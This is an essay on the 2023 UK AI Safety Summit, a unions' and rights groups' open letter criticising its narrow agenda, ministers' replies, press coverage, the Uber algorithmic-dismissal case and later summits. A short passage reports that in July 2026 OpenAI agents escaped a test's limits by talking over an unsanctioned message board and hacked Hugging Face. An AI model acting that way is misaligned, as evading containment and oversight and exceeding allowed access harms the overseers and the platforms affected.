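Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, gave perhaps the best argument for the summit's focus. Computer Weekly reported that he told participants nobody in the room knew for sure whether the next jumps in computing power would bring new capabilities or harms. He worried that progress could outrun society's ability to protect itself. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to prepare, because a government that waits for proof of a catastrophic danger may get it too late, while studying a risk that turns out to be imaginary takes few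 resources.

There were also practical reasons for a narrow agenda. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on other harms from AI. Biological and cyber attacks cross borders, whereas unfair dismissal is largely a matter for national law. A two-day meeting that included both China and the United States was more likely to agree on a few subjects than on many.

But Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often does no better than chance. His warning is fair, but it applies equally to predictions that the dangers will stay remote. Martin, who defended the summit, offers a better objection from his own field. He argues that governments once worried so much about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that they neglected the ordinary software flaws behind years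 of theft and disruption.

Much like Martin, the unions thought governments should deal with future risks without neglecting existing harms. The TUC's Mary Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that defining frontier AI was, for the unions, "quite a distant and technical question". Yet the TUC (2025) later wrote that today's AI is the least capable it will ever be, and that Britain has a duty to anticipate change. So the disagreement was about how the government should divide its attention. The narrow agenda would have done little harm if ministers had been dealing with workers' problems elsewhere.

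### Dismissal by algorithm

The signatories' first example of a present harm was being fired by an algorithm, and there was already a well-documented case. Worker Info Exchange, which signed the letter, had supported a group of mostly British Uber drivers who lost access to the app, and so effectively their jobs, after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. They relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

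Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed in April 2023. It found Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the reasoning behind the automated decisions. In October, a few weeks before the signatories wrote to Sunak, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

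The case supports the signatories' claim that such harms were real, and also the government's claim that addressing them did not require a summit. The drivers won under an existing law, and Britain had kept the same rule after leaving the EU. But enforcing that law took the drivers years of litigation against a large company.

But at home, Sunak's government was trying to relax that rule through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was before Parliament during the summit. The bill fell at the 2024 election, but the Labour government put very similar provisions into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and they took effect in February 2026. Previously, a company could let software alone make a serious decision about someone only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. Now it generally can, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such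 as health records.

The company must still tell the person about the decision, let them challenge it, and provide a human review if they ask. The Act also treats a decision as fully automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, which resembles the Amsterdam court's test. A British Uber driver can therefore still demand a human review, but usually only after the software has decided. The driver normally can't claim unfair dismissal either, because British law gives that right to employees, and the Supreme Court classed Uber drivers in 2021 as "workers", who have fewer rights.

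This is the best evidence for the signatories' complaint about priorities. The government said domestic policy would address harms like these, but its own bill would have weakened one of the main protections against them.

### How "remote" reads in 2026

Later events have given less support to the signatories' description of existential risks as "remote". In 2023 participants in the loss-of-control roundtable were reassured that AI systems needed human prompting, generally failed at long-term plans and could do little in the real world. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough.

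Other warnings followed in the autumn. In October METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company broadly agreed with the conclusions and called them serious. Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026) shows that by the end of November an MP was asking the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Loss of control is no longer only speculation, although none of this amounts to an existential catastrophe or proves that one is coming. A summit that ignored the risk in 2023 would now look negligent.

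The signatories' distrust of the companies has held up better. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked on behalf of a Commons committee for the parts of the METR report that Anthropic had withheld as commercially sensitive. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Campaigners in 2023 had often treated fear of advanced AI as useful to the companies, but Byrne cited the danger of advanced AI as a reason to make them answer to Parliament.

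## How the government, the press and later summit hosts responded

Ministers do not seem to have answered the letter publicly in 2023. PoliticsHome, Computer Weekly and Sky News all reported it at some length without quoting a government response. The Sky News report also appeared as Newsio's *Elon Musk and ChatGPT boss jet in for UK’s AI summit*. Two weeks after the summit, one of the coordinators collected dozens of reactions to it in Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). They did not include a reply from Downing Street, which the campaign would have had good reason to publicise.

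The government may still have replied. Sunak could have written back privately, a minister could have answered an MP in writing, or a spokesperson could have commented to another newspaper, such as the *Financial Times*, which reported the story first.

Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official, came closest to answering the letter on 8 November, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler suggested to him that some organisations had felt left out. The transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Mian saying that some of the reporting before the summit was "slightly overdone" and that officials had thought it really important to have civil society there. He did not mention unions in that answer, and Butler had not asked about them. When Michelle Donelan took questions on the summit in the Commons the next day, no MP brought up the letter.

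### The case ministers made

Ministers and organisers defended the summit in general terms. On its opening day, Donelan said in the UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* that it would gather "the right people with the right expertise", and officials described the participants as a "small, but focused group". They may not have been responding to the letter, since the government had been explaining its limit on numbers before the letter came out.

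Whether Donelan was right depends on what expertise the summit needed. A union official can add little on whether a model makes it easier to design a biological weapon, but one roundtable covered frontier AI's effects on society, a subject on which someone who represents warehouse or call-centre staff would probably know things that a machine-learning researcher doesn't.

Paul Scully, the junior technology minister, relied more on the consultation before the summit. In a written statement on 9 November, Scully (2023) told MPs that the government had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders", and that this had allowed a range of voices to shape the key decisions. He named no stakeholders and gave no example of a decision they had changed.

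Scully also reported that participants had disagreed about which risks should come first, but he noted that governments could work on frontier risks and existing harms at the same time. The TUC's Mary Towers had made a similar point to Sky News a week earlier. The remaining dispute was whether the government was really doing both.

Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, had pressed Mian on that point. Mian held that regulators could deal with present harms using their existing powers. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian could not tell him. Earlier in the session Clark had raised the government's voluntary standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms, which by his count had produced only six reports in over a year. Mian accepted that there was more to do. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group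 had complained about this kind of automated decision-making in the public sector, and the exchange supports her complaint better than anything in the letter does.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, gave the most detailed defence. According to Computer Weekly, he said after the first day that the private roundtables had included a range of opinions and some "tough questions" for the companies. He had an interest in saying so, but the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen, who did not, described the discussions similarly. She compared the companies' accounts of their own safety policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework. She said many of the campaigners, researchers and officials present had told the companies that these policies were not good enough.

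Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reports of the summit leaving out bias were wrong. Each roundtable had opened with a presentation from the government's AI safety team. One showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to people whose messages suggested they were working class. That flaw was in a model already in use, so the summit cannot have discussed only speculative risks. But Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that people still disagreed fiercely over whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

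Clifford also rejected the charge of regulatory capture. In his view, anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and the testing agreement put that burden on a few very large companies instead of the small firms that build products with their models. This reasonably answers the suspicion that big companies want strict rules, but not the opposite suspicion that they want to avoid rules. Clifford himself told MPs that the agreement was not binding and that in theory a company could "walk away from it tomorrow".

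In her Commons statement, Donelan raised a worry similar to one of the signatories', warning that frontier AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power in the hands of a few", according to Parallel Parliament. But when the Labour frontbencher Matt Rodda asked how the government would stop a company from abandoning its voluntary commitments, she described no mechanism. She said Britain would have to legislate eventually, but that passing a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months.

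### What Sunak said about jobs

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the discussions as "open and inclusive" and thanked everyone who had come. The published text does not mention jobs, but he spoke about them to reporters afterwards, apparently in answer to a question. According to BBC News' *AI summit*, he said people should see AI as a "co-pilot" that helps them at work, and that his answer to their anxiety was a world-class education system. He pointed to a planned qualification that would have all school leavers in England study some English and maths to 18, and to better technical training and adult education.

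Donelan was similarly optimistic a week later. She told MPs that 60% of today's jobs had not existed in 1940, and that AI would likewise create jobs nobody could yet imagine.

Both of them were responding to the common fear that machines will replace people. The signatories had not mentioned that fear. Their example was software that decides whom to sack, and a maths qualification does not help a driver who has been locked out of his app.

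Abigail Gilbert made a related objection the day after Sunak spoke, in the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023). She argued that AI tends to act as a co-pilot for people who already have well-paid jobs with a good deal of freedom, while for others it sets the pace of work. A representative of the Communication Workers Union had told the institute's conference that week that postal workers had to make more deliveries per shift for no more pay. A voice artist described losing work to models trained without consent on recordings from casting sessions. These examples illustrate what Sunak's co-pilot metaphor leaves out, but they are individual accounts from an event run by an organisation that wants regulation, so they don't show how common such treatment is.

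Gilbert wondered why Sunak had talked about work when it was not on the summit's formal agenda. She suggested American influence, the civil society guests at Bletchley, or the events on the Fringe as possible reasons, but not the letter.

The American government sounded more like the signatories. In a speech in London, Vice-President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the summit, called for attention to "everyday threats" such as discrimination and disinformation as well as existential ones. Connected by Data quoted Politico's remark that she was echoing civil society groups. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with work, but he signed it on 30 October, the day the coordinators released the letter, so it cannot have been a response.

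### How the press covered the letter

The campaign's record of its coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 39 online items, two news agencies and eight broadcasts from 30 October to 6 November. The 49 entries include the *Financial Times* exclusive, radio bulletins on LBC, and the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news.

This is the campaign's own count, and it is generous. ABC News, the *Houston Chronicle*, a trade magazine and the Associated Press itself each have an entry for what looks like the same Associated Press story. Further Education News ran its item under the headline of the coordinators' press release. All three *Guardian* entries are opinion pieces, and one is from 16 November, ten days after the period ends. The list also undercounts in one case, where a single entry covers eight regional BBC radio stations.

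Even so, it received a lot of attention for a 300-word letter. Its website had about 4,600 visitors, so most people who heard of the letter must have done so through journalists, who described it in quite different ways.

HR Grapevine's *Unions criticise Government for leaving workers out of AI summit* presented the letter as a workers' complaint, with "Concerned about our jobs" in the headline. International Employment Lawyer likewise described the summit as an event for Big Tech at the expense of workers' voices. This angle suited publications about employment and matched the letter's opening complaint, but the coverage gave little attention to the loan applicants and people under police surveillance whom the signatories had also mentioned.

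Sky News presented the letter as part of a dispute about risk, contrasting the "here and now" threat to jobs with the bioweapons and runaway machines in Sunak's speech the week before. But its headline began with Elon Musk and the head of OpenAI, and its science editor commented that the summit was starting to look significant. This was typical of the letter's coverage, as many of the articles the campaign logged were summit previews that cited the letter for criticism of the event.

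A long PoliticsHome preview treated the letter as one of several problems for the summit, along with Conservative anger at the invitation to China, doubts about which leaders would attend, and fears that the meeting would achieve nothing. Computer Weekly gave the fullest account of the signatories' argument, reproducing most of the letter alongside Sunak's case against rushing to regulate.

By the end of the summit, the letter was only background in press coverage. BBC News gave it two sentences near the end of its article on Sunak's "co-pilot" remark, saying that the signatories had wanted more discussion of employment law, small businesses, policing and profiling. This summarises their examples fairly but omits their accusation that the companies wanted to shape the rules.

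Like the unions and rights groups, some founders and investors were annoyed about the guest list. The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023) quoted their complaints that the organisers had favoured big tech companies over start-ups. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, also thought the agenda leaned too far towards long-term risks. She wanted it to focus instead on helping the AI industry thrive, which was not what Amnesty or the TUC wanted from the summit.

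### Mozilla's letter

On 31 October, the day after the coordinators released their letter to Sunak, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The two letters are easy to confuse because Mozilla had also signed the first. But Mozilla's letter was about whether developers should make their models openly available, which the letter to Sunak does not discuss.

Supporters of open models say outsiders can inspect and adapt them, which keeps a few American companies from controlling the technology. Opponents reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Clifford told MPs that this was among the hardest questions at the summit.

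The signatories also differed. Mozilla's included Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, which releases open models itself. A letter signed by a senior figure at one of the largest technology companies cannot substitute for one that objected to the power of such companies.

Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* discussed Mozilla's letter and the attendees' communiqué, which it also called an open letter. The campaign listed the article among its press coverage, although the article does not discuss the letter to Sunak.

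### Favourable verdicts and public opinion

Many observers thought the summit had gone well. The Institute for Government, a think tank, published two articles about it by Matthew Gill. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, he noted the criticism of a "narrow cast list" but credited Sunak for trying to lead. In the second, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, he judged that the attempt had worked. Sunak had secured the testing agreement, a permanent safety institute, an international scientific report and a series of further summits. Gill thought that two weeks earlier, this would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible.

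Gill found Sunak's interview with Musk oddly deferential, called the summit's aims narrow, and suspected that other countries had "humoured" Britain's wish to lead as much as they had embraced it. He also thought British influence over AI might already have peaked.

Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, called the summit "something of a coup for Mr Sunak". In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, one researcher said it had beaten expectations for a first meeting. Clark told PoliticsHome that the summit was a success, but that the government still had fundamental questions to answer about its own approach.

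These favourable verdicts are compatible with the letter. Gill was asking whether Sunak had achieved his aims, while the signatories were questioning those aims and the choice of participants. The verdicts do count against the broader label of "missed opportunity", because a larger and more varied meeting might not have produced an agreement with the companies, or one that China would sign.

The public seems to have sympathised with both sides. Savanta surveyed 2,060 people across Britain for PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*, published as the summit was about to begin. Of these, 76% said it was important for the UK to host it and 15% said it was not. The pollsters also asked whether various organisations had too much or too little influence over AI policy:

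| | Too much influence | Not enough influence |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 55% | 8% |
| UK government | 31% | 23% |
| Charities and civil society organisations | 19% | 26% |

The first row is good news for the signatories. The last is less so, since only about a quarter of people wanted civil society to have more influence, and nearly a fifth thought it already had too much. PoliticsHome reported no figures for trade unions. It reported polling on which countries should have been at Bletchley, but not on which organisations.

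Seventy percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on employment prospects. But when Savanta asked which kind of harm mattered most for the summit, 31% chose national security, more than chose any other option. This was close to the government's priority. Only 26% felt able to explain what AI is to someone else, so many of these opinions were probably not very firm.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

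The signatories had asked to take part in the work after Bletchley as well as in the summit itself, and most of that later work was up to other governments. MPs asked Clifford whether the next two summits would also concentrate on safety. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the hosts would decide, though South Korea and France had both agreed to host on the understanding that theirs would be AI safety summits.

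Britain had a second chance to draw up a guest list when it co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Scully had announced it as a "mini virtual summit", which did not suggest that many more people would be invited. His successor, Saqib Bhatti, presented the summit to MPs as building on the legacy of Bletchley rather than correcting it (House of Commons, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

France made a bigger change. It dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 meeting, the AI Action Summit, and chose the future of work, which had not been on the formal agenda at Bletchley, as one of five themes. India, which hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, put more weight on economic development and on giving poorer countries access to AI.

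These broader agendas addressed the part of the signatories' complaint that Bletchley had been too narrow. They did not in themselves meet the demand for an equal seat, since a government can hold a session on the future of work without giving unions a say in any decision. The letter probably had little to do with the change. France wanted to attract investment and India wanted to speak for the developing world, so both had reason to widen the subject regardless of the letter.
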